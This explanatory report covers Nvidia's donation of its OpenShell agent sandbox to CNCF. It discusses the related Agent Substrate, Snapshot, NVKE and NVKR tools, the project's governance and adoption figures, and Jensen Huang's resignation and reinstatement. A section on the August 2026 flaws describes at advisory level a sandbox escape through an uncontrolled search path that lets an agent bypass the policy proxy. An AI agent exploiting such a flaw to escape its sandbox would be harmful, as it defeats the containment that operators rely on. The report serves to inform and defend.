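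A company that doesn't want individual staff to make such decisions can apply one policy to all sandboxes, and the gateway then rejects policy changes for any single sandbox. Withdrawing a permission does not always take effect at once. According to Nvidia, the new rules apply to the next web request or connection, but some long-lived connections that are already open continue under the old rules.

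### The security flaws of August 2026

These controls depend on OpenShell's own code being sound. On 25 August 2026, Nvidia disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenShell. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged users to install the necessary updates.

The most serious flaws scored 9.9 on the industry's ten-point severity scale. One let an attacker escape from the sandbox, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer security team. The attacker needed only basic access and no help from a user. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) attributes the flaw to an uncontrolled search path, meaning a program looked for a component where an attacker could plant a false one. The flaw affected versions up to 0.0.33. Red Hat's September preview used 0.0.85, so users who had kept up with releases were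 no longer exposed.

The other flaw with a score of 9.9 was in the interface that creates sandboxes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) attributes it to an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. This shows why OpenShell's network policy lists what an agent may reach instead of what it may not. An omission from that list usually causes an inconvenience rather than a security hole.

Several flaws were less severe. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65091* (2026) gives a score of 8.8 to one that let a malicious gateway run commands on computers that connected to it. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65086* gives 6.8 to a similar weakness in the part of OpenShell that runs commands inside a sandbox. The flaw most relevant to model calls was in the inference proxy, where an attacker with local access could read or alter some information. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65085* (2026) scores it at 5.2.

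The sandbox escape is the most troubling flaw for Nvidia's claims about OpenShell, because an agent that escapes may be able to bypass the proxy, even if the policy is well written. Serious flaws are common in software this young, and publishing them gives users a reason to update. The flaws also help explain why Barkley mentions the expertise of outside security professionals as a benefit of the donation.

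## Agent Substrate, Snapshot and the Kubernetes tools announced with OpenShell

OpenShell restricts what agents can do, while most of the other software in Nvidia's announcement makes agents and models cheaper to run. Agent Substrate and Snapshot both save a running program's memory and restore it later, Agent Substrate for agents and Snapshot for the servers that run AI models. NVKE and NVKR help companies set up and maintain the underlying Kubernetes clusters.

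### How Agent Substrate suspends idle agents

Agents spend much of their time waiting for a person to reply, a test to finish or a model to answer. According to *Where Kubernetes falls short for AI agents* (Ibryam, 2026), an interactive agent can be idle for up to 95% of a session, though the share depends on the application. For many agents this hardly matters, because one container serves many users and a database stores their conversations. The waiting gets expensive when every agent needs its own sandbox, for example to run code or keep files (Baeke, 2026, *Agents that sleep on your own Kubernetes cluster with Agent Substrate*).

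Nvidia's *Agent Substrate* (2026) describes two unsatisfactory ways to run such agents on plain Kubernetes. The operator can keep a Pod running for each agent and pay for memory that is idle most of the time. Alternatively, Kubernetes can create a Pod whenever an agent has something to do, but choosing a machine, fetching the container image and setting up the network takes seconds. That delay is acceptable for a web service that runs for weeks, but an agent may only need to run a ten-millisecond command. Deleting the Pod afterwards also loses the agent's state.

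Google released Agent Substrate in May 2026, around its I/O conference, with little publicity, according to *How Google Agent Substrate Works*, a page by the software company Solo.io. The system keeps a small pool of Pods, called workers, running all the time, and many agents take turns on them:

1. An agent finishes a step and has to wait. The application decides that it is safe to suspend the agent.
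2. Agent Substrate saves the agent's memory and files as a snapshot and frees the worker.
3. A message or a result arrives for the agent, and Agent Substrate looks for a free worker.
4. It restores the snapshot on that worker, and the agent continues where it left off.

Kubernetes manages only the workers, so it doesn't have to create anything when an agent wakes up. Restoring an agent takes less than 500 milliseconds, according to *NVIDIA expands Kubernetes opportunities for MSPs* (Vizard, 2026). Each active agent gets its own gVisor or MicroVM sandbox, so agents that use the same worker in turn remain separate.

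Agent Substrate is easy to confuse with Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes add-on that creates the agent's Pod for OpenShell. CNCF's *why sandboxing your agent is not enough* (2026) explains that Agent Sandbox makes an agent's Pod secure and manageable, while Agent Substrate is meant to run more agents, start them faster and reduce waste.

Nvidia recommends Agent Substrate for coding assistants and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting many tasks and receiving a score for each. These attempts need many sandboxes in short bursts. Researchers could also use Agent Substrate for brief GPU jobs, such as compiling and timing a piece of code.

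### An illustrative case with 1,000 agents

Suppose a company has 1,000 open agent sessions, each active 5% of the time. On average, 50 agents are active at once and the company needs about 50 places to run them, compared with 1,000 if every session had its own Pod.

Fifty workers would be too few, because the number of active agents varies. If agents became active independently, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. More than 50 agents would be active almost half the time, but there would rarely be more than 70. Real agents are not independent, because staff start work at similar hours and a scheduled job may wake hundreds of agents at midnight. If 15% of the sessions were active in the busiest hour, the company would need 150 workers.

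Saving and restoring an agent also occupies a worker. If each burst of work lasts ten seconds and saving and restoring add one second, the average number of occupied workers rises from 50 to 55. With one-second bursts, it doubles to 100. For very short pauses, leaving the agent where it is works better.

Nvidia is contributing "request parking", which queues new requests in Agent Substrate's router until a worker is free. This works well for a peak of a few seconds, but users would notice the delay during a longer one.

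Published claims about the savings vary. Nvidia promises ten times as many agents as with standard containers. *Introducing Agent Substrate* (CNCF, 2026), a conference talk abstract, mentions more than 30 agents per worker, and Solo.io's example has 250 agents on eight Pods, or about 31 each. Even with no allowance for peaks, thirty agents can share a worker only if each is active about 3% of the time or less. Nvidia's figure seems more realistic for the example company with 1,000 agents, since ten agents per worker would mean 100 workers, twice the average need.

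Baeke tried Agent Substrate on a small local cluster with an agent that calls Anthropic's Claude model. The post describes the project as "a bit early" for most of Baeke's customers, who would generally prefer a managed service from Microsoft's Azure anyway. Azure already offers sandboxes that suspend and resume similarly, so Agent Substrate mainly appeals to companies that want to run such sandboxes on their own clusters.

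### Connections to OpenShell, Dynamo and KAI Scheduler

Barkley says the planned integration of Agent Substrate with OpenShell is meant to let companies secure and govern agents in the cloud and on their own premises, but gives no design or date for it.

The two projects overlap somewhat. Ibryam explains that Agent Substrate already sends outgoing requests through a gateway that checks the destination and can add a key that the agent never receives. Filtering the contents of a request requires an additional policy. OpenShell has more detailed rules about which program may make which request, so it would be sensible for OpenShell to supply the rules and Agent Substrate to control when and where each agent runs.

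Combining them may be difficult because an agent in Agent Substrate can wake up in a different Pod each time. Kubernetes attaches its security policies to Pods and similar objects, and CNCF's *Is a Pod the Right Deployment Unit for an AI Agent?* (2026) questions whether that still makes sense when Pods are only interchangeable workers. OpenShell also currently creates one Pod for each agent and another for its supervisor. The integrated version would presumably have to attach the policy and credentials to the agent's session and apply them before the restored agent runs its next command. Agent Substrate already gives each agent a short-lived identity certificate, which could help. Its developers are still designing a built-in way for an agent to act with a particular user's permissions.

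Nvidia is also connecting Agent Substrate to two of its existing open-source projects. One of them, Dynamo, distributes requests to AI models across many GPUs. It tries to send an agent's next request to a GPU that still holds intermediate results from the earlier conversation, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. Dynamo also estimates how soon the model will start to answer and passes the estimate to Agent Substrate, which can keep the agent in place during a short wait, or suspend it during a long one and wake it just before the answer arrives.

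KAI Scheduler controls where work runs on a cluster that several teams or jobs share. It places Agent Substrate's workers alongside training jobs and model servers. Nvidia is also contributing a design for pausing agents that use a GPU, and this design should work with other manufacturers' chips too.

### Why a model server starts slowly

Before a model can answer requests, a server has to load it and prepare it for the GPU. In its post introducing Snapshot, Nvidia (2026) divides this "cold start" into six steps:

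1. Obtain a machine.
2. Load the container image.
3. Start the inference engine, the program that runs the model.
4. Copy the model's weights into GPU memory.
5. Compile the model's operations into code that runs fast on that GPU.
6. Record common sequences of GPU operations, so that the server can later start each sequence with a single command.

Nvidia's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that a company running a frontier-scale model locally has to fit all of the model's weights in GPU memory. Its example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 464 GB even when compressed, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026).

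*Cloudburst*, an engineering blog post, gives timings for a cold start of a smaller model, with 122 billion parameters, on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. It took 695 seconds, including 531 to load the weights. Nvidia noted when it introduced Dynamo Snapshot, Snapshot's forerunner, that the GPUs are reserved but do no useful work throughout a cold start. If demand suddenly rises, customers may wait several minutes for the extra capacity. An operator can avoid this by keeping spare copies of the model running, but then pays for GPUs that are mostly idle.

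### What Snapshot saves and skips

With Snapshot, the operator starts a model server normally once. When the server is ready, Snapshot saves the contents of its system and GPU memory as a checkpoint. To add another copy, Kubernetes starts a new Pod from the checkpoint, and the server continues from the saved moment. This skips the usual steps of loading weights, compiling, and recording GPU operations.

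Snapshot still has to move the weights, because they are part of the checkpoint. Nvidia's largest checkpoints reach 1 TB across eight GPUs, and its slowest restore took 42.7 seconds. Reading 1 TB in that time requires more than 20 GB per second, so Snapshot needs very fast storage. The model in *Cloudburst* loaded at about 0.25 GB per second, assuming one byte per parameter. If slow storage was the reason, Snapshot would have saved much less time there.

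Making a checkpoint takes between 15 seconds and five and a half minutes. In all of Nvidia's tests, making and restoring a checkpoint took less time than a single cold start, so a checkpoint saves time from its first use. A checkpoint works only on machines with the same GPU model and driver, so an operator who updates the driver has to make new checkpoints.

Nvidia's *Snapshot*, the documentation for the Dynamo version of the tool, labels the tool experimental and warns that it may work only in some set-ups. The tool also runs a program in "privileged mode", with far more access to the machine than a container normally has. This is a drawback on clusters that also run agents, since an attacker who took over that program could do a great deal of damage.

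Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots* describes a similar system that the company built for its own cloud customers, and reports that it cuts start-up time by more than 80% for some workloads. Nvidia's version is free, and other companies can build it into their own services.

### Tests by Nvidia and two partners

Barkley reports tests by two cloud companies, Crusoe and Saturn Cloud, on Nvidia's HGX B300 systems. Crusoe used the model GLM-5.3. Saturn Cloud measured how long the inference engine vLLM took to start, but Barkley does not name the models it ran. The speed-ups in this table for both companies are calculated from the reported times, and Saturn Cloud's assume that the shorter cold start corresponds to the shorter restore.

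| Test | Hardware | Cold start | With Snapshot | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, several models | B200 | Minutes | 3.6 to 42.7 seconds | 8 to 36 times |
| Crusoe, GLM-5.3 | HGX B300 | About 8 minutes | 31 seconds | About 15 times |
| Saturn Cloud, shorter start | HGX B300 | 2 minutes | 6 seconds | 20 times |
| Saturn Cloud, longer start | HGX B300 | 8.5 minutes | 34 seconds | 15 times |

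The partners' results fall within Nvidia's own range, which makes them more believable. But neither company is independent of Nvidia, which calls both design partners. Crusoe contributes code to Snapshot and presented its result as joint work with Nvidia. Saturn Cloud has built support for Nvidia's data-centre software into its product.

Customers could also wait longer than the measured times, because Nvidia's measurements leave out the first two steps of a cold start, obtaining a machine and loading the container image. Image loading can be slow enough to matter, as Crusoe published a separate post about slow loading only four days earlier. Barkley doesn't make clear whether the partners' times include these steps, and doesn't give the number of GPUs or the type of storage. The improvement would probably be smaller on a cluster that has slower storage or has to obtain new machines first.

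### NVKE and NVKR

Many customers who rent GPUs want to use them through Kubernetes but would rather have the provider run the cluster. The provider has to create clusters on request, isolate customers from one another, install updates and repair failures. New hardware adds to this work. Nvidia (2026) describes configuring Kubernetes for its Vera Rubin GPUs as "complex and error-prone", because drivers, operating system, networking and other software all have to work together.

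NVKE and NVKR automate different parts of this job (Nvidia, 2026). NVKR produces the software for the machines, including operating system images, container images and packages. Each of its "recipes" specifies a tested combination of exact software versions and a GPU generation. Anyone who builds from the same recipe should get the same result, which makes faults easier to trace. A company can use NVKR without NVKE, so Vizard's description of NVKR as best practices for deploying NVKE is too narrow.

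NVKE creates and manages the clusters. The provider first installs a management cluster, on servers that NVKE requests through Infra Controller, another Nvidia program. The management cluster creates a cluster for each customer, with its own machines and its own control plane (the part of Kubernetes that makes decisions for the cluster). Customers can choose from a list of tested Kubernetes versions and don't have to manage operating system images.

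The tools are for what Nvidia calls AI factories, data centres that produce or sell AI computing. Two companies that operate them, Firmus and SK Telecom, are integrating both tools. Six software companies, including Mirantis and Spectro Cloud, are building parts of the tools into their own products. Vizard also expects an opportunity for managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses.

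Both tools are in public preview, so their behaviour may change between releases, and Nvidia does not recommend them for production. Engineers can try NVKE on a single machine without a GPU.

Nvidia says the tools will not replace mainstream Kubernetes distributions, according to *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure* (Kerner, 2026). A distribution is a packaged version of Kubernetes that a company tests and supports, such as Red Hat's OpenShift. NVKE and NVKR supply components for a provider's own service, and the provider remains responsible for operations and customer support. Nvidia also has a business reason to avoid competing with distributions, because several of its launch partners sell Kubernetes products. Some competition still seems likely. Kerner writes that the tools "touch the same turf" and will get access to the latest GPU hardware, which could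 attract providers that want to offer new GPUs quickly.

### How the free tools help Nvidia sell chips

Snapshot, NVKE and NVKR belong to the DSX AI Factory Platform, a collection of designs, simulation tools and software for planning, building and running GPU data centres. Its software layer, DSX OS, also includes Dynamo and KAI Scheduler. Saturn Cloud adds the metering and billing that providers need.

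Nvidia has a commercial reason to give this software away. A cloud provider earns nothing from a GPU until customers can use it, and a small provider may not have the engineers to build its own Kubernetes service. If Nvidia supplies most of the software, the provider can start selling sooner and has more reason to buy GPUs. Sales to small providers are especially useful to Nvidia because these companies mostly depend on its chips, while its largest cloud customers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own AI chips.

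The tools may also make it harder to switch to another GPU manufacturer. Snapshot's checkpoints work only with the GPU model that produced them, and NVKR's tested combinations are for Nvidia's hardware. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to modify NVKE and NVKR for rival chips, but somebody else would have to adapt and test them.

Snapshot could reduce GPU sales, since a company that can add capacity in seconds needs fewer spares. Nvidia presumably expects to gain more than it loses. A GPU that spends more time on paid work is worth more to its owner, and lower costs may lead customers to use AI more.

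Agent Substrate has a weaker connection to chip sales, as most of its agents need ordinary processors and memory. Nvidia says it contributes because companies are building proprietary systems for agents that bypass Kubernetes, and it wants to keep this work open. It also has a commercial interest, because if agents moved to the large cloud companies' own systems, those companies would have more influence over which chips the agents' models run on. On Kubernetes, any provider with Nvidia GPUs can compete to run the models.

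## What changes when OpenShell moves to a foundation

Anyone could read, copy and modify OpenShell's code before November. The donation affects who owns the name, who approves changes to the official version and which rules the developers must follow. The licence is still Apache 2.0, which lets companies build the code into closed-source products that they sell.

### What Nvidia hands over

CNCF's charter requires each project to transfer its name and logo to the Linux Foundation. Anybody can publish a modified copy of OpenShell, but the owner of the name decides which version may be called OpenShell, and most users will install that version. Nvidia now has to follow the Linux Foundation's trademark policy like everyone else.

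Contributors keep the copyright to their code after the move and license it to everyone under Apache 2.0. According to the repository index Ecosyste.ms, OpenShell already included a Developer Certificate of Origin in March, a short text in which contributors confirm that they have the right to submit their code.

A company that controls a project alone can release later versions under a stricter licence. In 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud servers, to the Business Source License, which lets people read the code but restricts competitors' use of it. CNCF doesn't allow its projects to use that licence, so Nvidia can no longer do the same with the official OpenShell. Like anyone else, Nvidia can still make a closed product from the code. For a company deciding whether to build on OpenShell, this protection is probably the most valuable part of the donation.

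The code repository has also moved. On 22 October it was still in Nvidia's GitHub account. By 10 November, Barkley was linking to a separate account named "ai-openshell", although the post still calls the software "NVIDIA OpenShell". A GitHub account's administrators decide who can change its code, so the move transfers control only if people outside Nvidia help run the new account.

### The application and the vote

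CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee decides which projects to admit. A project usually joins the CNCF Sandbox in four steps:

1. Its developers fill in a public form on GitHub, which asks among other things how the project fits in with CNCF's other software.
2. CNCF closes the application without a review if it fails a basic requirement, such as an acceptable licence or a list of maintainers.
3. The committee considers applications about every two months and votes on them.
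4. If the vote succeeds, the developers complete the handover, including the name, the logo and the repository.

Before CNCF (2020) simplified the process, an applicant needed a committee member as a sponsor and a recommendation from one of the foundation's special interest groups to get a vote. CNCF said the Sandbox should allow open governance and remove legal obstacles to using and contributing to a project. This helps large companies, whose lawyers may already have approved CNCF's terms for Kubernetes and so wouldn't have to review new terms written by Nvidia.

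Barkley does not give the date or result of the vote on OpenShell. The announcement also doesn't mean the handover was complete. Red Hat's *Onboard OVNK as a CNCF Sandbox Project* records that the developers of a networking project had one month after acceptance to finish the remaining steps. The same deadline for OpenShell, counted from the announcement, would fall around 10 December.

### Who the maintainers are

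Maintainers can approve changes to the official code. CNCF requires at least three of them, from at least two employers, and the project must publish their names and employers before it applies. Three Nvidia engineers would count as representing one organisation, even if they also belonged to other groups on GitHub.

In March, Ecosyste.ms found that the repository had a "code owners" file, which assigns parts of the code to particular reviewers, but no maintainers file or governance document. OpenShell's developers must have added a list of maintainers since then, unless CNCF made an exception. Barkley doesn't name any maintainers. If CNCF applied its usual rule, at least one works outside Nvidia. Red Hat seems the most likely employer, since it describes itself as a key contributor.

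The rule guarantees outsiders a place among the maintainers but not a majority. Two people from Nvidia and one from Red Hat would satisfy it.

### Sandbox, Incubating and Graduated

CNCF has three levels for active projects. It expects different things of the software at each:

| Level | Condition of the software | Use in production |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Experimental, with frequent changes that may break users' set-ups | A few organisations at most |
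| Incubating | More stable, with fewer breaking changes | Successful use by a small number of organisations |
| Graduated | Mature and reliable, with comprehensive security measures | Widespread |

There is also an Archived status for projects that have become inactive or that CNCF no longer recommends.

Admission to the CNCF Sandbox means that the project has an acceptable licence and that CNCF's committee thinks it could be useful. It does not certify that the software is secure, reliable or popular, so a bank learns very little from it about whether OpenShell will contain its agents. CNCF warns that a Sandbox project may fail, and its committee starts to evaluate adoption only when a project applies for the Incubating level.

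A project can skip the Sandbox and apply directly for the Incubating level. OpenShell would have been a weak candidate, since its developers were still releasing breaking changes a week before the donation. The project's description in March was "alpha software" for "one developer, one environment, one gateway", and Nvidia still used that wording on the Python package index in June.

### What OpenShell must show to advance

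To reach the Incubating level, OpenShell's developers will have to show that the software has become more stable and that organisations depend on it. They must find five to seven adopters willing to be interviewed. A committee member acting as sponsor then examines the project's releases, governance and other records, and talks to the adopters.

The other committee members have about a week to comment on the sponsor's findings, and the public has two weeks. Promotion requires a two-thirds majority of the committee. Moving from Incubating to Graduated follows the same procedure with stricter criteria.

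CNCF estimates that promotion takes five to 15 months from application. If OpenShell's developers had applied on the day of the donation, they could have expected a result between April 2027 and February 2028. They will probably need longer, because they first have to make the software more stable. CNCF also suspends promotion votes for the four weeks before each of its big conferences in Europe and North America.

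Security is likely to be the hardest part. CNCF strongly recommends that Incubating projects go through a joint review with its security group, which helps them prepare for an audit. Its Sandbox rules don't require such a review. In March, *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026) said that companies would want to see outside security audits and examples of production use in regulated industries before adopting OpenShell. Eight months later, Barkley mentions neither. An audit would be especially useful after the sandbox escape that Nvidia disclosed in August.

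### Nvidia's adoption figures and the repository data

Barkley's figures are hundreds of organisations and tens of thousands of contributions. Public data can test the second figure better than the first.

GitHub numbers a project's issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) in one series. At the start of November, Good First Issue, a site that helps programmers find tasks, listed OpenShell issue number 5094. People and programs had therefore opened about 5,100 issues and pull requests in the roughly 250 days since the repository was created, or about 20 a day. That is a lot for such a young project, but well short of tens of thousands.

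There were even fewer finished code changes. A copy of Nvidia's repository from the end of May contained 425 commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The copy may have been slightly out of date, and the project grew considerably afterwards, but reaching tens of thousands of commits by November would have required a far faster pace.

Nvidia may have counted comments and code reviews as contributions. OpenShell has about 5,100 issues and pull requests, so an average of three comments, reviews or commits on each would bring the total to just over 20,000. Nvidia may also have included the separate repository where people share ready-made sandboxes. The claim is believable on such a broad count, but readers who took "contributions" to mean code improvements would get an exaggerated impression.

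AI agents may also account for a good part of the activity. OpenShell's developers use agents to sort incoming issues, investigate problems and write code after a person has approved the plan, and they expect outside contributors to use agents too. A high total therefore doesn't necessarily mean many people take part.

Interest in the project has clearly grown. GitHub users can give a repository a star, which works like a bookmark:

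| Date in 2026 | Stars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 3,768 | Ecosyste.ms |
| May | 5,615 | SourcePulse |
| Start of November | 20,646 | Good First Issue |

The figure for May comes from SourcePulse's *OpenShell by NVIDIA*. Many people star a project they never install, so the growth in stars doesn't confirm that hundreds of organisations use OpenShell. The claim of hundreds is plausible if it includes trials. CNCF's interviews with adopters would be a better test, because the committee would ask the organisations directly.

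### Red Hat, SAP and Canonical

Red Hat is the most prominent outside contributor. Red Hat and Nvidia engineers are integrating OpenShell into Red Hat's AI platform so a company can set and monitor the rules for its agents in one place, according to Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents*. The companies sell this platform together as Red Hat AI Factory with NVIDIA. They also offer a preview of confidential containers, which use hardware protection to limit the damage if an attacker takes over an agent.

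Demand for OpenShell grew partly because OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread very quickly at the start of 2026. *Red Hat introduces sandbox for OpenClaw agents* (Hof, 2026) reports an interview in which Pete Cheslock of Red Hat told the analyst Dave Vellante that companies began to ask what such an agent could access and do. OpenShell helped them answer some of these questions.

The business software company SAP is building OpenShell into its SAP Business AI Platform, and its engineers help develop the runtime, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. SAP also plans to offer NemoClaw, Nvidia's ready-made combination of programs for agents, in SAP's own agent-building tool. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, worked with Nvidia on a version of OpenShell that installs and updates easily on Ubuntu, and announced it in June in *Securing AI agent workflows on Ubuntu with the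 new NVIDIA OpenShell snap* (2026).

These companies started contributing well before the donation, so they did not need a foundation to do so. They are also Nvidia's business partners. A substantial contribution from an Nvidia competitor, such as another chip maker, would be better evidence that neutral ownership works. Google comes closest so far because it has its own AI chips and has worked on connecting OpenShell to Agent Substrate, but it is also one of Nvidia's big customers.

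### The donations of March 2026

Nvidia had made two similar moves in March at KubeCon Europe in Amsterdam. It donated its Dynamic Resource Allocation driver, which Kubernetes uses to assign Nvidia GPUs to containers. The driver can divide one GPU among several containers or reserve a specific amount of memory for a job. On the same day, the KAI Scheduler joined the CNCF Sandbox.

The driver became part of Kubernetes. Nvidia described this as a change from vendor governance to full community ownership. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* explains that developers at other companies can now propose changes and influence the driver's direction without going through Nvidia. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat were among the eight companies working with Nvidia on it.

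The driver's handover was more complete than OpenShell's because Kubernetes already had experienced maintainers from many companies and an established way of settling disagreements. OpenShell entered CNCF as a separate project, so its existing developers presumably still run it. Nvidia's engineers will probably remain important to the driver too, because they know the GPUs best.

The KAI Scheduler is a closer precedent. Eight months after joining the Sandbox, it has its own website, and Nvidia still includes it in DSX OS and is connecting it to Agent Substrate. The project is evidently active, but these developments all come from Nvidia and don't show whether anyone else has gained a say in it. Barkley's November post does not mention the driver.

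### Who controls OpenShell after the donation

Jim Zemlin, the chief executive of the Linux Foundation, says in Nvidia's announcement that the donation gives developers "a shared foundation to build on" and a chance to shape how agent security evolves. His praise is unsurprising because his organisation received the project, but there is a good argument behind it. OpenShell can run agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Ashley warned in March that if companies made it their standard, Nvidia would control the limits on agents that use its competitors' models. After the donation, Nvidia can't withdraw the standard or put it under a stricter licence, so rivals have less to fear from it.

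Ashley compares OpenShell with Linux and Kubernetes, which became standards partly because their open licences allowed competing companies to agree on them. Ashley's main worry was that Nvidia would not invest enough. If OpenShell never got beyond preview quality, someone else could take the code and make it the standard.

The move could also improve security, because a company has more reason to pay its engineers to look for flaws when it has a say in how the project fixes them. It is unclear whether many companies will do so, since careful security review is expensive and those that don't pay for it also benefit. The donation doesn't change outside experts' access to the code, which they could already inspect.

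OpenShell's maintainers make the everyday decisions, and CNCF's committee mostly decides whether a project enters, advances or leaves. Using the software does not give an organisation a vote, so Kelly's report that the community and the organisations using OpenShell will now govern it goes too far. Barkley's claim that the companies building OpenShell into their products will govern it is more accurate, but only if those companies supply enough maintainers.

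Suppose OpenShell had nine maintainers, seven of them from Nvidia, and decided disputes by majority vote. It would satisfy CNCF's rule on employers, but Nvidia could still reject any proposal or, for example, prioritize features that work best with its own network cards. The two outsiders could object in public, and the committee could consider the imbalance when OpenShell applied for promotion. The outsiders could also start a rival version, but they would need a new name and would have to persuade users to switch.

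One company often dominates a CNCF project. The analyst firm RedMonk found in 2018 that particular companies did most of the work on almost all of the foundation's projects except Kubernetes. Google dominated gRPC, for example, and Uber, which started Jaeger, was by far its largest contributor. These figures are old, and CNCF was much smaller then. But a 2026 article summarised on daily.dev argues that Red Hat, Microsoft and Google lead contributions to CNCF as part of their product strategy, because contributors can shape the defaults that everyone else uses.

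RedMonk did not think this was necessarily bad, and it is hard to see how a complicated security project could survive without somebody paying for full-time developers. At this stage, Nvidia losing interest in OpenShell is probably a greater danger than its influence over the project. The container runtime rkt is an example of what can happen. CoreOS, which created it, donated it to CNCF in 2017 and continued to do most of the work. Red Hat bought CoreOS the following year, development slowed, and CNCF archived rkt in 2019.

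Nvidia has a strong reason to keep working on OpenShell for now, because NemoClaw runs its agents inside it. If Nvidia lost interest, Red Hat and SAP would have engineers who know the code and products that depend on it. Under the old arrangement, they could have continued with a copy. With the foundation holding the name and the repository, they could continue OpenShell itself, and its users would not have to move to another project.

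## Huang's resignation and whether it buried the announcement

Nvidia donated OpenShell during a scandal about its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had led the company since co-founding it in 1993. The scandal centred on his relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In 2024, American investigators began examining whether Megaspeed had sent some there, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

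### From the first reports to the resignation

The acquaintance was publicly known long before the scandal. Reuters' *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026) dates the first reported link to October 2025, when The New York Times wrote that the two had socialised and that federal investigators were looking into Megaspeed. Huang stayed in his job for another year after the Times report.

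The scandal began in late October 2026. The analyst Nick Patience heard Huang speak at Nvidia's conference in Berlin on 21 and 22 October, and recalls that the Times published its "first story about Alice Huang" a week later, which would be around 29 October. The 2025 report came earlier, but the Times story set off the events that followed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, also described the scandal as two weeks old by 12 November. Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026) instead dates the disclosure of the relationship to a Financial Times report on 6 November. Both dates could be right if the Times focused on Alice Huang's business and the Financial Times was more explicit about the relationship.

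According to *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the Times reported on 8 November that Huang had had an affair with a woman whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. China denied the spying allegation. Huang apologised that weekend for having been "unfaithful to my wife". The board announced an inquiry the day the Times report appeared, but Patience notes that it also said Huang would carry on "without interruption".

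Three days later, on 11 November, the Times cited Nvidia employees in reporting that Huang had also had a relationship with an executive who reported directly to him. This report had nothing to do with China, but it created a different problem for the board because a chief executive has a say in the pay and promotion of direct subordinates.

Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director on 12 November, with immediate effect. Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don't care* (2026) describes him as having spent weeks denying the allegations of infidelity and fighting to keep his job. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and the director Harvey Jones became Nvidia's first chair. Previously, the company had only a lead independent director and Huang set the board's agendas, which may help explain why the directors had so little practice dealing with him.

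### The board's change of mind

For a week, the board seemed determined to manage without Huang. Nvidia kept its internal investigation open, according to *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the quarterly earnings call on 17 November, Jones said the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week and pulled down the shares of other AI companies. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some investors feared Nvidia would no longer support the many smaller companies it invests in. Elon Musk and other technology executives lobbied for Huang. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board itself thought the board had made a huge mistake.

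President Trump joined in publicly on 20 November, telling reporters, "I would love to see Jensen be given a second chance" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*). Huang later told senators that Trump had also telephoned twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered the board access to officials who could reassure it about his return.

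On 23 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three positions. It said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that Huang posed no risk to national security. Trump said he had "convinced" the board. The vote came six days after the earnings call, before Nvidia had finished its own investigation. The fall in the share price and the pressure from Washington are likely reasons for the decision, though the directors have not said which mattered more.

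Investors reacted favorably at first. Nolan reports that the shares were up 29% just before trading opened and about 34% at midday. CNA's *Jensen Huang’s stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026) puts the day's rise at 31.5%.

The gain lasted two weeks. After a drop of more than 5% on 7 December, the shares were back at about their level before the reinstatement, according to Tangermann (2026), in *FBI Opens Criminal Investigation Into Nvidia*. A 24% fall cancels a 31.5% rise because it starts from the higher price. The shares lost 17% in the last five days, so most of the fall came in the week when Huang testified to Congress. They had also lost almost 40% over six months, but part of that period came before the scandal, so it would be wrong to blame Huang's conduct for the entire decline.

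### What Huang admits and what officials suspect

According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang admitted the relationship to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that he met Alice Huang in 2023 and that the relationship began in the second half of 2024 and ended in 2026. He also acknowledged leaving electronic devices with her. Asked whether he had misled the board, he said that he "did not volunteer" his affairs and that the directors had not asked him directly until recently.

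In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denies the more serious allegations, that he gave Alice Huang confidential information and that he believed she was a spy. He was less firm about the first in a private interview with House committees two days before the hearing, when he said he did not believe he had given her anything sensitive. That wording comes from a summary of the interview in ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026), which may account for the difference.

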